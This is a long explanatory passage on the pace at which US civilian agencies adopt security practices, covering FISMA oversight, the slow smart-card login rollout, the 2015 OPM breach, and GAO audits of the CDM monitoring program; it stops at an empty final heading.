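# How quickly US federal agencies adopt modern cybersecurity practices, and what it suggests for state-run AI projects

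## How a security practice becomes a federal requirement

The US executive branch includes about 100 civilian agencies, which are those outside the military and the intelligence services. They range from the Treasury to bodies as small as the Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council, and their computer systems hold tax forms, personnel files and loan records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, has treated federal information security as a high-risk area since 1997. Agencies reported 32,211 security incidents in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* overview. The law requires agencies to plan, report and undergo evaluation every year, so there are extensive records of how quickly they adopt better defenses. These records are also relevant to how well a state-run AI project would protect its systems.

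Most of the defenses are ordinary. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a card or security key, in addition to a password, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. Event logs record what happened on a system, including who logged in, which files they opened, and what they changed. Investigators use them to find and reconstruct intrusions. Endpoint detection and response is software on each computer that watches for malicious behavior and lets defenders act on it. Zero trust is a way of designing a whole network so that it checks every request for access, even from users and devices already inside. Older designs checked people at the edge and then let them move fairly freely inside.

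### Who answers for what

The governing law is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which replaced most of a similarly named 2002 act. It makes each agency mainly responsible for its own security. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, the agency head must protect information in proportion to the risk and the harm a breach could do, and this duty also covers systems that contractors run for the agency. The head delegates authority over compliance to the chief information officer, who appoints a senior official with security as a primary duty. The agency must test its controls at least once a year, keep a process for fixing the problems found, and send a yearly report to the White House, the Department of Homeland Security, Congress and GAO.

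The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, sets security requirements for federal agencies through memoranda, oversees compliance and must report to Congress by March 1 each year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies defend their networks. The U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* lets Homeland Security issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow, although CISA cannot penalize an agency that doesn't. OMB can revise or repeal a directive that conflicts with OMB policy. CISA may install and run monitoring tools for an agency only at the agency's request, but since 2021 the law has let it hunt for threats inside agency networks without asking first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes the technical standards that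 underlie these requirements.

The inspector general, the independent auditor inside a department, evaluates the department's security program every year or hires an outside firm to do so. The U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* (2017) requires these evaluators to test a representative subset of systems, so most systems at a large department go untested in a given year. GAO periodically reviews the government as a whole and reports to Congress.

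Classified and military systems have a separate chain of authority, which runs through the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. Public data mostly exclude these systems. GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) presents performance data on 23 large civilian agencies but omits the Defense Department, which had classified its own data.

### From order to audit

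A security practice becomes a federal requirement when someone with authority puts it in writing and sets a deadline. For event logs, OMB director Russell Vought (2026) issued the current order, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, on May 22, 2026. It gave CISA 90 days to publish technical guidance, and the agencies' deadlines all count from the day that guidance appears. Each agency's written plan is due within 90 days, and targets then rise in three steps. For log collection, an agency must have usable logs from 50 percent of the hardware and software in a system by day 120, 80 percent by day 180 and 90 percent by day 320. Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* that the guidance came out in August 2026, so the 90 percent target falls in the summer of 2027, more than a year after the order.

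This stage produces a written requirement and a timetable, and delays can occur before or after they are issued. If CISA had published late, every later date would have slipped without any agency missing a deadline. In other cases, the order may not exist yet. GAO's *Information Security* page lists a 2026 recommendation, still open, that OMB issue updated rules for networked devices and a timeline for carrying them out.

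Agencies draft their budgets long before the federal fiscal year, which starts on October 1 and is named for the year in which it ends. In *Administration Cybersecurity Priorities for the FY 2026 Budget*, Young and Coker (2024) told agencies which security investments to include in their requests. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that they signed the memo on July 10, 2024, nearly fifteen months before fiscal year 2026 began. If a new security order arrives after an agency has submitted its request, the agency must wait for a later budget or take the money from something else. This stage produces a line in a budget, and even that line can be delayed when agencies close. The titles on OMB's list of memoranda show three shutdowns in fiscal year 2026: one from the end of September to November 12, 2025, one of a few days around the start of February, and one at Homeland Security, CISA's parent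 department, from February 13 to April 30.

The purchase stage ends in a signed contract. Agencies can buy alone or through a shared program such as Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), which has supplied them with network monitoring tools and dashboards since 2012. According to GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025), the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, sets up the CDM contracts with Homeland Security. Homeland Security pays for the initial installation, and the agency pays for upkeep from then on. Fifteen of the 23 agencies that GAO surveyed reported trouble with upkeep costs, including license renewals that did not line up with the government's funding cycle. To get a closer view of technology buying in general, OMB required chief information officers to send it monthly lists of approved contracts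 from May through October 2026, according to *OMB Issues New Policy on Federal IT Transparency and Acquisition Oversight*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

After the contract is awarded, deployment increases coverage, the share of systems, devices or users for which the practice is in operation. Under CDM, a private contractor installs and configures the tools, and agency staff then have to run them. Staff turnover can complicate this work. Twelve of the 23 agencies told GAO of problems with turnover outside the agency, for example at CISA or the contractor, and one described the burden of teaching its internal processes to the contractor's new staff.

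Agencies then report on their own security. Their chief information officers answer hundreds of data requests and send the results to OMB every quarter. CDM was meant to automate much of this, but officials at seven agencies told GAO that they had to correct its data by hand for their FISMA reports, three of them every time. OMB's instructions can also come late. The Federal Privacy Council lists the security reporting guidance for fiscal year 2025 under the date January 15, 2025, three and a half months into that fiscal year.

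The audit comes last, and it covers a period that has already ended. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), by the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general, came out on July 14, 2026, and covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Audits of small agencies can come out sooner. Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026) covers the year to March 31, 2026. An accounting firm did the evaluation, and the inspector general published it in August. Dating a practice by its first appearance in an audit therefore gives a date that is at least months too late.

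### Plans, tools, coverage and outcomes

Saying that an agency "has" multifactor authentication could mean that it has planned for it, bought the tool, deployed it on some share of its systems, or kept attackers out with it. An agency can have a plan without the tool, or the tool without much coverage, and even full coverage may not stop a skilled intruder. Audits often measure plans and purchases because documents and contracts are the easiest to inspect.

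Inspectors general rate agencies' security programs on a five-level scale. At level 2, an agency has written policies but does not carry them out consistently. At level 3 it does carry them out consistently, and at level 4 it also measures whether they work and adjusts them. OMB regards level 4 as effective. SBA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)* report describes a program at the Small Business Administration that resembles level 2, with policies in place but uneven practice. FHFA OIG (2026) found that the Federal Housing Finance Agency complied with FISMA but that its security program was not effective. An agency can follow the required procedures without reaching the level of maturity that counts as effective.

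An overall rating of "effective" doesn't mean the same thing at every agency, because inspectors general may take an agency's circumstances into account and call a level 3 program effective. In fiscal year 2022 the Environmental Protection Agency scored 3 in all five areas of the evaluation and was rated effective, while the Interior Department scored 3 in three areas and 4 in the other two and was rated not effective. Inspectors general rated 15 of the 23 civilian agencies not effective that year, a count that partly reflects how strict each inspector was. GAO asked OMB in 2022 for a more precise rating scale, but OMB declined, arguing that the existing one was precise enough and left room for context.

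Coverage figures are better evidence if the reader knows what they count. One agency's officials gave GAO an example about encryption, the scrambling of stored data. In it, an agency has ten systems. Nine consist of a single server each, and all nine servers encrypt their data. The tenth consists of 100,000 devices holding sensitive data, and none of them does. The agency can truthfully report that 90 percent of its systems encrypt stored data, even though only about 0.009 percent of its machines do. The example is deliberately extreme, but every percentage in the federal record depends in the same way on what is being counted.

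Evidence on whether defenses stop attacks is scarcer. The most direct evidence comes from a red team, a group that an organization authorizes to attack it as a real adversary would. Thirteen of the 23 agencies had one in fiscal year 2022, and only 318 of 6,218 systems, about 5 percent, went through a red-team exercise. Incident counts can't replace this evidence, because the drop from 35,277 reported incidents in 2017 to 30,659 in 2022 could mean fewer intrusions or fewer detections. The largest category in 2022 was "other/unknown", so in many cases the agency had not recorded how the incident happened.

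### Two measures of lag

"Slow" can mean late by the government's own timetable or late by comparison with everyone else. Let *t*(*p*) be the date when coverage reaches a share *p*, for instance 90 percent of systems. Then:

Deadline lag = *t*(*p*) − deadline

Comparative lag = *t*(*p*) for agencies − *t*(*p*) for companies

Suppose an order requires 90 percent coverage by December 2022, and agencies reach that level in June 2024, while private companies reached it in June 2021. The deadline lag is 18 months and the comparative lag is three years. If companies had instead reached 90 percent in June 2025, agencies would still have missed their deadline, but the comparative lag would be minus one year because agencies would have been ahead of the private sector.

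Deadline lag is easier to obtain because orders carry dates, but an agency can look punctual or late simply because OMB's deadline was easy or impossible to meet. Comparative lag avoids that problem but requires two sets of data that count the same practice in the same units at the same share *p*. Company surveys seldom match federal metrics that closely.

Often *t*(*p*) is unknown because agencies have not reached the target. If coverage was still below *p* when last checked, on date *s*, then *t*(*p*) is later than *s*, and the deadline lag is more than *s* minus the deadline. This lower bound counts only the delay up to the date of the check. The same reasoning gives a lower bound on comparative lag when companies have reached *p* and agencies have not. When neither group has reached *p*, comparative lag has no known bound, and its sign is unknown.

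OMB's previous event logging order, issued in 2021, set a deadline of August 2023. GAO found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed it, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). GAO's report came four months after the deadline, so it cannot show that those agencies were more than four months late, though they may have taken longer to comply. OMB rescinded the order in May 2026. Counting the lag as 33 months, from the deadline to that date, would require a check that spring showing that the agencies still fell short. Vought wrote that some of the old requirements had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective "for most agencies", which suggests that many never met them, but he did not say when anyone had last checked.

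## Stronger logins and the 2015 Office of Personnel Management breach

The event-logging order lasted less than five years. The rule requiring federal staff to log in with a smart card is much older, so it is easier to estimate how far agencies lagged behind its deadline. In one case, the delay also helped an intruder steal security-clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency that manages the civil service and at the time ran background checks for most of the government.

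### A card for every employee

President George W. Bush ordered a common identity card for federal employees and contractors on August 27, 2004, mainly to keep terrorists out of buildings. The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-12* (2004) gave the Commerce Department six months to write a technical standard. Once the standard was published, agencies had eight months to require the card, "to the maximum extent practicable", for entering buildings and logging in to computers. National security systems were exempt. Commerce published the standard on February 25, 2005, so the agencies' deadline fell in late October 2005.

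The resulting personal identity verification card carries a chip. To log in, an employee puts the card in a reader and types a PIN. The card protects an account only if the agency has also switched off password logins.

OMB gave agencies a slower timetable. In *Implementation of Homeland Security Presidential Directive (HSPD) 12*, its director, Joshua Bolten (2005), required little more by October 2005 than a proper process for background checks. Agencies had another year to start issuing cards and requiring new staff to use them. They had until October 27, 2007, two years after the president's deadline, to finish phasing in "issuance and use" for everyone else.

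Most of the effort went into handing out cards. *Validating and Monitoring Agency Issuance of Personal Identity Verification Credentials*, by OMB's administrator for electronic government, Karen Evans, repeated the 2007 deadline in January of that year, and OMB later let agencies negotiate other dates. Nineteen days before the deadline, the trade reporter Jason Miller wrote that OMB was confident every employee and contractor would have a card in time. The latest progress report at that point, which ran to the end of June, showed only a handful of agencies had made headway.

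By December 2010, 4.5 million of 5.7 million employees and contractors, about 79 percent, had cards, according to a Homeland Security memo that OMB director Jacob Lew circulated in *Continued Implementation of Homeland Security Presidential Directive (HSPD) 12*. But only 1.2 percent of users had to log in with a card that year, according to Miller's June 2015 article *OMB to agencies*.

Lew's order of February 2011 tried to change that through the budget. New systems had to accept the cards immediately. From October 2011, agencies had to upgrade their existing systems to accept them before spending development money on anything else. Agency officials complained of another unfunded mandate, according to SecureIDNews' *White House demands agencies actually use PIV cards* (2011). GAO looked into the delay that year and found that agencies had given card logins low priority and had no procedure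 for people without a card. Officials also blamed a lack of money.

Three years later, Route Fifty's *HSPD-12 at 10 years* (2014) still described use of the cards as "dismally low". In December 2014, OMB put the share of users required to log in with a card at 42 percent. By then, more than 90 percent of agency personnel held one, according to SecureIDNews' *Cyber sprint forces two-factor auth into fed government*. Nine agencies, including NASA and Veterans Affairs, did not require a second factor even from privileged users (administrators and others with access to most or all of a network). Four did not require any employees to log in with a card: Labor, Housing and Urban Development, the Small Business Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

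In December 2014, agencies were more than seven years past OMB's deadline of October 2007 and more than nine years past the president's. Both figures are lower bounds on the delay, because coverage was still below half. Some of the delay was permitted, since the directive asked only for what was practicable and OMB had agreed to later dates with some agencies, but that flexibility can hardly explain why 58 percent of users were still not covered. Coverage had risen by about 41 percentage points in four years, and at that pace agencies would have finished around 2020.

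### Two intruders at OPM

OPM was among the worst agencies at requiring stronger logins. Around the time of the breach, 99 percent of its network's users needed only a password to log in, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

OPM's leaders had plenty of warning. *OPM* (2016), the House Oversight Committee's transcript of its hearing on June 16, 2015, shows the committee's Republican chairman, Jason Chaffetz, reading out years of reports by OPM's inspector general. The inspector general had rated the agency's security a "material weakness", an auditor's term for the most serious kind of failing, since 2007. In the 2009 report, the inspector general blamed a lack of leadership, policy and guidance. In 2012 the chief information officer's staff disputed the rating, arguing that OPM had lost no sensitive data that year, and the inspector general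 replied that it had lost some in numerous incidents. By November 2014, an intruder had been inside the network for six months. That month's report, which followed a reorganization, softened the rating for security management to a "significant deficiency". It also found that 11 of 47 major systems lacked a valid authorization, the formal approval to operate that should follow a security review, and that OPM did not require multifactor authentication as OMB's rules demanded.

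OPM also received warnings from US-CERT, Homeland Security's computer emergency response team. In 2012 US-CERT told the agency that its servers had malicious software called Hikit, according to The Register (2016). On March 20, 2014, it told OPM that someone was taking data out of the agency's network. The fullest chronology of what followed is a 241-page report by the House committee's Republican staff, which Krebs on Security (2016) summarized. The staff used the name Hacker X1 for the intruder US-CERT had spotted.

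OPM and US-CERT decided to watch X1 and learn what they could before removing the intruder. Meanwhile, X1 took manuals and other documents that showed how OPM's systems were laid out. On May 7, 2014, someone else, Hacker X2, logged in with the credentials of an employee at KeyPoint, a contractor that did background investigations for OPM. X2 installed malware and a backdoor, a hidden way to bypass the normal login, and nobody noticed.

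Later that month OPM saw X1 load keystroke-recording software onto the computers of several database administrators. X1 was getting close to the security-clearance files, so on May 27 OPM expelled X1 in an operation it called the "Big Bang". The staff believed they had cleared the network, but X2 was still there.

X2 copied the background investigation files in July and August 2014, took 4.2 million personnel records in December, and began taking fingerprints on March 26, 2015. OPM found the first sign of this intrusion on April 15, 2015, 343 days after the May 2014 login. The sign was traffic to opmsecurity.org, a domain registered to "Steve Rogers", the real name of the comic-book hero Captain America, as Dark Reading reported.

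The thefts covered background files on more than 21.5 million people and fingerprints from 5.6 million of them. Clearance files can record drug use, debts and consultations about mental health. The files could also help expose CIA officers, because the CIA did its own background checks. A supposed State Department employee with no file at OPM might well work for the CIA. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had pulled a number of officers out of the embassy in Beijing for this reason. Krebs on Security noted that the intrusion was widely attributed to hackers working with the Chinese government.

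### Who was at fault, and would a card have helped?

The House Oversight Committee's Republican staff concluded in *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had ignored their inspector general, underrated the threat and failed to invest in security. The staff called this a failure "of culture and leadership, not technology" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*).

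The argument rests mostly on two decisions by OPM: delaying a detection product and not fully enforcing card logins. After the March 2014 alert, OPM's director of IT security operations recommended deploying a product from the security company Cylance. According to SecurityWeek, the agency did so only after it discovered X2 thirteen months later, and the product then consistently detected threats. The staff argued that if OPM had fully enforced card logins when it first learned that hackers were after background files, it could have "significantly delayed or mitigated" the theft. Elsewhere they went further, writing that a second factor for remote logins "would have precluded continued access".

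The milder version holds up fairly well. X2 logged in with a contractor's stolen credentials, and the password alone would have failed if OPM had also required the matching card. OPM had only 48 days between the US-CERT alert and X2's login, but OMB had given agencies 45 days to make much the same change in June 2006, when it ordered two-factor authentication for all remote access. OPM adopted it in January 2015, about eight years and five months after the deadline.

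The rollout would have had to include contractors, though. Bolten's 2005 instructions covered them, but agencies tended to start with their own staff. Nextgov's *OPM to Fully Do Away with Passwords for Network Access* (2015) reports that in October 2015 every OPM employee needed a card to get onto the network, but some outside users still did not. If OPM had rushed out cards to employees first in the spring of 2014, the KeyPoint account could easily still have accepted a password.

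The stronger claim, that a second factor would have shut out an intruder who was already inside, fits the chronology badly. Officials said in 2015 that the January change had stopped the hackers from taking any more data, according to Miller. But the House staff's timeline shows X2 starting to take fingerprint data in late March. The two accounts conflict, and the House timeline is later and more detailed. A backdoor would explain how the theft continued, since an intruder who has one doesn't need to log in again. Card logins would have done the most good before May 7, 2014 and much less afterwards. This is somewhat uncertain, because OPM kept such poor records of its network traffic that the House staff could not establish exactly how the attackers got in and stayed.

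The House Oversight Committee's Democrats published their own memo, *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), on the same day. They said the Republicans had neglected the role of contractors. According to the memo, the attackers had used a contractor's credentials to disguise their first movements and had stolen federal employees' data from private companies as well as from OPM, and the government's security requirements for contractors were inadequate. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, had already confirmed that the attackers used a contractor's credentials. At the second hearing, on June 24, 2015, the senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, quoted her testimony, called the contractor KeyPoint the weak link, and asked why the company lacked the logs to determine how much data the attackers had taken (House Oversight Committee, *OPM Data Breach*, 2017).

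This defense of OPM is weaker than it looks. Contractors will lose passwords, and a second factor is meant to stop attackers from logging in with a password alone. KeyPoint lost the credentials, but only OPM could require a card to log in to its systems. The memo is more persuasive about the data that attackers took from the contractors' own computers. No login rule at OPM would have protected those files, and the government could have asked for better security in its contracts.

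The Democrats also defended OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, whose resignation Chaffetz had demanded at least five times. They pointed out that neither the intelligence agencies nor anyone else had noticed X2, and that OPM caught the intruder with tools Seymour had deployed. In a separate letter, the House Oversight Democrats showed that OPM had found the malware five or six days before a product demonstration there by CyTech, the company some press reports had credited with the discovery. Dark Reading adds that OPM was already running one Cylance scanner before April 2015. So OPM was less passive than the Republican account suggests and deserves the credit for the discovery, but this doesn't explain why it waited more than a year to deploy the more powerful Cylance product.

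In *Report on Cyber Intrusions at OPM*, OPM's acting director, Beth Cobert (2016), disagreed with many aspects of the Republican report but devoted most of her reply to what had changed since. By then OPM required multifactor logins, had hired a new chief information officer and had put its security staff under a single official. Her account of the agency in 2016 is fair, but it barely answers the charge about 2014.

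The larger problem with blaming OPM's leaders is that many other agencies had made the same choice. Four large agencies required no card logins, and nine let their most powerful users in without a second factor. Archuleta had been in office for only about five months when US-CERT called, and the inspector general's complaints had begun years earlier. Chaffetz said at the second hearing that OPM had spent about $577 million on information technology since 2008, roughly 80 percent of it on legacy systems, which are the hardest to fit with card logins. He also partly blamed OMB, which had the coverage figures and had let them stay low for years. Poor leadership is a reasonable explanation for the unused Cylance product, but only a partial one for the lack of card logins, since the leaders of other agencies had neglected them too and OMB had tolerated it.

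### Thirty days in the summer of 2015

In June 2015, after the second OPM breach, the federal chief information officer, Tony Scott, ordered a 30-day "cyber sprint". Stronger logins were one of its four main tasks. According to Miller's sources, OMB wanted every privileged user to log in with a card by mid-July, and 75 percent of all users by mid-to-late August. Federal News Network's *The impact of two-factor authentication on security* (2015) reported preliminary results showing that civilian agencies had gone from 42 to 72 percent. Labor, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had each risen by 65 to 78 percentage points.

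The sprint raised the share of users with stronger logins by 30 percentage points, when it had been rising by about ten points a year. More than a quarter of users still relied on passwords, so agencies still had not met OMB's 2007 deadline more than seven and a half years after it passed.

The push worked quickly partly because the slow work was already done. More than 90 percent of personnel already had cards, with the background checks completed and the chips paid for, and many agencies only had to stop accepting passwords. The result therefore doesn't show that the government can roll out strong logins from nothing in a month.

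But people had already had the cards for years, so something else must have changed in June 2015. The theft had made the danger hard to dismiss, and OMB took advantage of that. The President's Management Council, made up of the departments' deputy secretaries, reviewed each agency's progress, so the orders no longer went only to technical staff. An OMB team helped agencies with specific technical problems. At one agency, administrators who missed the deadline were to lose their accounts until they complied. Steph Warren, the chief information officer of Veterans Affairs, told Miller that offices there had once needed only an anecdote about why cards wouldn't work, but now had to demonstrate it.

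The Defense Department had used the same kind of pressure much earlier. In 2006 it barred anyone without a Defense Department smart card from its network, and by 2015 use of the card was universal, according to Biometric Update's *Federal agencies slow to adopt two factor authentication*. Civilian agencies had a similar card and deadline, but for most of the decade their employees could still log in without the card. This is good evidence that enforcement mattered more than technology for ordinary network logins. It isn't conclusive, because the breach, the new supervision and the technical help all came within a few weeks of one another, and no agency went without them for comparison.

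Technology did hold back the rest. The Commerce Department had 97 percent of privileged users and 76 percent of all users on strong logins early in the sprint, but some of its older applications could not read a card. An official at another agency said the obstacles included Linux servers, Apple computers, tablets, lost cards and employees who had never received one. Veterans Affairs exempted staff who treat patients from its July deadline because locking a doctor out of a medical record could harm a patient. Agencies could reach 72 percent without solving most of these problems.

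OPM's experience shows how much a coverage figure can leave out. In its action report, the agency called itself a leader in strong authentication. But the OPM Office of the Inspector General found in its fiscal year 2015 audit that the agency still did not require multifactor authentication for its systems, which violated OMB's rules. Until early in fiscal year 2016, people could also log onto the network without a card if they used a device that OPM had not issued. OPM then closed that loophole, but FedScoop reported that the next audit found individual applications still accepted a username and password. An employee could therefore be fully covered when logging onto the network but not when logging into a database on it.

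### Codes, cards and fake login pages

Some second factors are much easier to defeat than others. In a phishing attack, the attacker lures an employee to a fake copy of a login page. If the second factor is a six-digit code from a phone, the employee types the password and the code into the fake page, and within seconds the attacker's software uses both to log in to the real site. Codes sent by text message fail in the same way. So do phone prompts to approve a login, because an employee who is trying to log in expects a prompt and taps "yes".

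With a card or a security key, a small device that plugs into a computer, there is nothing for the employee to type that would be of use to the attacker. The chip holds a private key, a secret number that never leaves it, and the site can check the chip's answers with a matching public key. A login goes like this:

1. The site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the challenge, which means that it combines it with the private key to produce an answer that no other chip could produce.
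3. The site checks the signature with the public key and lets the user in if it matches.

An attacker in the middle could try to relay the challenge and the signature. Security keys prevent this because the browser includes the page's web address in what the key signs. If the employee is on a fake page, the address is wrong and the real site rejects the signature. The login usually fails earlier, because the key has no credential for the fake address. A smart card gives similar protection when the computer uses it to set up the encrypted connection to the site. The signature then covers details of that one connection and won't work on any other.

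Neither device protects a computer that an attacker already controls. Malware can wait until the employee has logged in and then act as that employee, and a backdoor like X2's bypasses the login. A card also doesn't protect an account that still accepts a password as a fallback, so the number of cards issued is a poor measure of how many accounts a phisher could open.

The 72 percent figure dates from 2015 and is too old to describe federal logins now. Strong logins were evidently still not universal in May 2021, when Executive Order 14028 gave agencies 180 days to adopt multifactor authentication. OMB's 2022 zero trust strategy then required phishing-resistant methods for agency staff.

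## Network inventories and the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program

An agency needs a current inventory of its devices, the software on them and the people who can log in. It can't require card logins on a system or patch a server if it doesn't know the machine exists, and it can't spot an intruder's laptop without knowing which laptops are its own. It also needs to know how many devices it has to calculate what percentage of them a defense covers.

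Large departments can't keep such a list by hand, because devices join and leave their networks every day. Homeland Security started CDM in 2012 to automate the work at civilian agencies, and the first contracts followed in August 2013. The program aims to reduce agencies' exposure to insecure settings and known flaws, help them respond to incidents, give the government a clearer view of its own security, and save work on the yearly FISMA reports.

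### From a laptop to the federal dashboard

Some CDM tools scan the network for devices, such as a laptop in a field office, and others monitor traffic to detect devices when they send or receive data. Other tools list each device's software, record its settings and check it for known vulnerabilities. Homeland Security asks agencies in its guidance to update this information at least every 72 hours, with some flexibility for business needs.

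The tools send their data to a collection point, where software compares the laptop with what the agency expects. The laptop counts as authorized only if the records link it to a system that the agency secures under FISMA. Its settings should match a federal benchmark, which is a set of instructions for configuring a product securely. Agencies may adapt the benchmarks to their own needs.

The results appear on the agency's dashboard, which should alert staff to urgent problems. CISA's federal dashboard draws on all the agency dashboards, so CISA and OMB can compare agencies. A risk score called AWARE (agency-wide adaptive risk enumeration) puts the agencies on a common scale. The score depends on how serious each vulnerability is, how long it has been there and whether it affects a system whose failure could be catastrophic.

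An error in the list of devices carries through to every later step. Suppose an office has ten laptops, eight of which have an important patch. The tools might miss a laptop or record one twice, for instance by treating its wired and wireless connections as separate machines.

| What the tools record | Laptops listed | Listed as patched | Apparent coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every laptop once | 10 | 8 | 80% |
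| One unpatched laptop twice | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| One unpatched laptop not at all | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| One unpatched laptop not at all, one patched laptop twice | 10 | 9 | 90% |

The duplicate in the second row makes the office look worse than it is and may send a technician looking for a machine that doesn't exist. The missing laptop in the third row is more dangerous, because the office looks better than it is and nobody will patch the laptop. When both errors occur together, the total is correct, so checking it against purchase records wouldn't reveal either one.

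Such errors have been common. In one part of one agency's network, GAO found in 2020 that the tools had given at least two identifiers to about 40 percent of the devices. OMB requires agencies to report at least 90 percent of their government-furnished equipment through CDM. If an agency had 1,000 devices and the tools found only 700 but recorded 40 percent of those twice, they would produce 980 records. An agency that counted records instead of devices would appear to have reported 98 percent of its equipment.

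### Four areas of work

CDM has four capability areas. Asset management covers the hardware, software, settings and vulnerabilities on the network. Identity and access management covers who is on the network, what each person may do, how they prove their identity and whether they have had security training. Network security management covers activity on the network and at its boundary, and includes endpoint detection and response. Data protection management involves finding and classifying sensitive data, stopping people from sending it out, and limiting the damage after a breach.

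Homeland Security originally planned to begin with asset management and leave the other three areas for later. In 2018 it decided that agencies could work on all four at once.

Contractors called integrators design a solution for each group of agencies and install the tools. By April 2020 there were six groups. Grouping agencies lets the government buy licenses in bulk, but it also gives each agency less direct control over the company working on its network. Officials at five of the eight agencies that GAO interviewed for its 2020 audit said they had no direct oversight of the installation and had to take problems to Homeland Security. Officials at five agencies also said that plans not tailored to their networks had caused problems. At the Small Business Administration, the integrator's tools for tracking software made computers malfunction and crash, so the agency did without them.

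CDM is cheap to join because most agencies pay only for upkeep, and small agencies in a shared service don't pay even for that. The low cost also makes it easy to underestimate what the program requires. All eight agencies interviewed in 2020 had underestimated or not fully planned for the staff time and resources they would need. One hadn't realized that its own staff, not the integrator, would have to install new hardware. By 2025, 13 of 23 agencies were reporting difficulty with the rising cost of running the tools.

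Letting a tool's license lapse can quickly weaken security. The Indian Health Service's license for its vulnerability scanner expired around June 2019, and the agency did not get a new one until October. For about four months it could not update the scanner to detect newly discovered flaws.

In January 2020 Homeland Security estimated that CDM would cost $10.9 billion through 2031; GAO later put the figure at around $10 billion. The estimate includes what agencies spend on upkeep as well as Homeland Security's own costs, so it is much larger than CDM's yearly budgets at CISA would suggest.

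### The 2020 audit of three agencies

For its August 2020 audit, GAO examined the CDM tools at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. It sorted 27 agencies into three groups by size and chose from those furthest along in acquiring tools. Three agencies can't represent the whole government, but this selection should, if anything, have made the program look better.

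All three agencies had deployed most of the CDM tools and said their tracking of hardware had improved, including by finding devices they hadn't known about. None had a reliable hardware inventory. The Indian Health Service had linked its devices to its systems in its own documents, but in a format that the CDM tools couldn't use, and it lacked the staff to re-enter the information. None of the agencies' tools recorded when someone had fixed a vulnerability, so staff could waste time on flaws that were already gone.

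The federal score also affected which work agencies prioritized. The Federal Aviation Administration had adapted the benchmarks to its own needs for only three of its 19 operating systems. Its staff considered adapting the rest a low priority, partly because Homeland Security calculated the score from the unmodified federal benchmarks. The Indian Health Service compared its settings only with its own version, which it found more useful. The program required agencies to compare their settings with both the federal benchmarks and their own versions, but neither agency fully did so.

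All three agencies had working dashboards that supplied data to Homeland Security, but none used its dashboard to make security decisions, mainly because the data was poor. The Federal Aviation Administration and the Small Business Administration relied on other tools instead. A count of agencies with a dashboard would have included all three, though the dashboards made little difference to how they managed risk. Homeland Security had already ordered new dashboards in late 2019 because the old ones had widespread operational problems.

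GAO now lists all 15 of its 2020 recommendations for correcting these faults as implemented, but some of the fixes were slow. In May 2025, nearly five years after the audit, the Indian Health Service was still working on two of its three recommendations.

### The 2025 audit of 23 agencies

GAO's next major audit of CDM ran from March 2024 to June 2025 and covered the 23 large civilian agencies. GAO compared program documents with CDM's four goals, interviewed officials and surveyed every agency, after testing the survey with specialists at three of them. All 23 replied. The audit was much broader than the 2020 one but shallower, because GAO relied mainly on what agencies said about their tools, whereas in 2020 it had examined the tools themselves.

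GAO concluded that CDM was meeting two of its goals, reducing exposure and improving incident response, and partially meeting the other two. Of the 23 agencies, 22 said the program had helped reduce their exposure, but only 14 reported an improvement in incident response. Four of the other nine were using their own response tools, as the program allows.

These are fairly soft measures of success. The agencies gave opinions on a scale from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful", and an agency could find CDM helpful without knowing how many flaws it had removed. Still, these agencies pay for the upkeep and complain freely about other parts of the program, so their near-unanimity is decent evidence that the basic tools are useful.

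The program only partly met its goal of a clearer view across government, mainly because 21 of the 23 agencies had not fully implemented network security and data protection. Officials at several agencies said they were waiting for guidance from CISA. CISA planned to overhaul both areas in fiscal year 2025 and run pilots, but had not committed to a schedule.

The figure of 21 makes agencies look less protected than they probably were. GAO's survey split the two areas into 11 components, and an agency that had finished ten could still be among the 21. Some agencies may also have had good tools outside CDM. Still, the figure shows that CISA could not rely on the program for a full view of how agencies guarded their networks and data.

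CDM also fell short on FISMA reporting. Four agencies said it had helped to automate their reports, but all seven that corrected its data by hand had to do so at least 20 percent of the time. Twenty agencies reported problems with data quality or with combining data from different sources, and 16 had trouble with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices. The fault that GAO had found at three agencies in 2020 was widespread five years later. GAO did not measure the share of duplicate devices again, so it is unclear whether the fault had become less severe.

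By June 2025, nearly 13 years after CDM began, its basic tools for finding devices and flaws were in broad use, but the harder work on network security and data protection remained unfinished at almost every agency. The delay in those two areas was somewhat shorter than 13 years, because Homeland Security had scheduled them for later and opened them to all agencies only in 2018. Even so, agencies had been waiting seven years for guidance.

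The harder areas probably also depend more on the agency. A scanner that can find a Windows laptop at the Labor Department can find one at the Treasury, so a contractor can repeat much of the installation. A contractor can also install data protection software, but the agency has to decide which files are sensitive, where they belong and who may send them elsewhere.

### Progress since the audit

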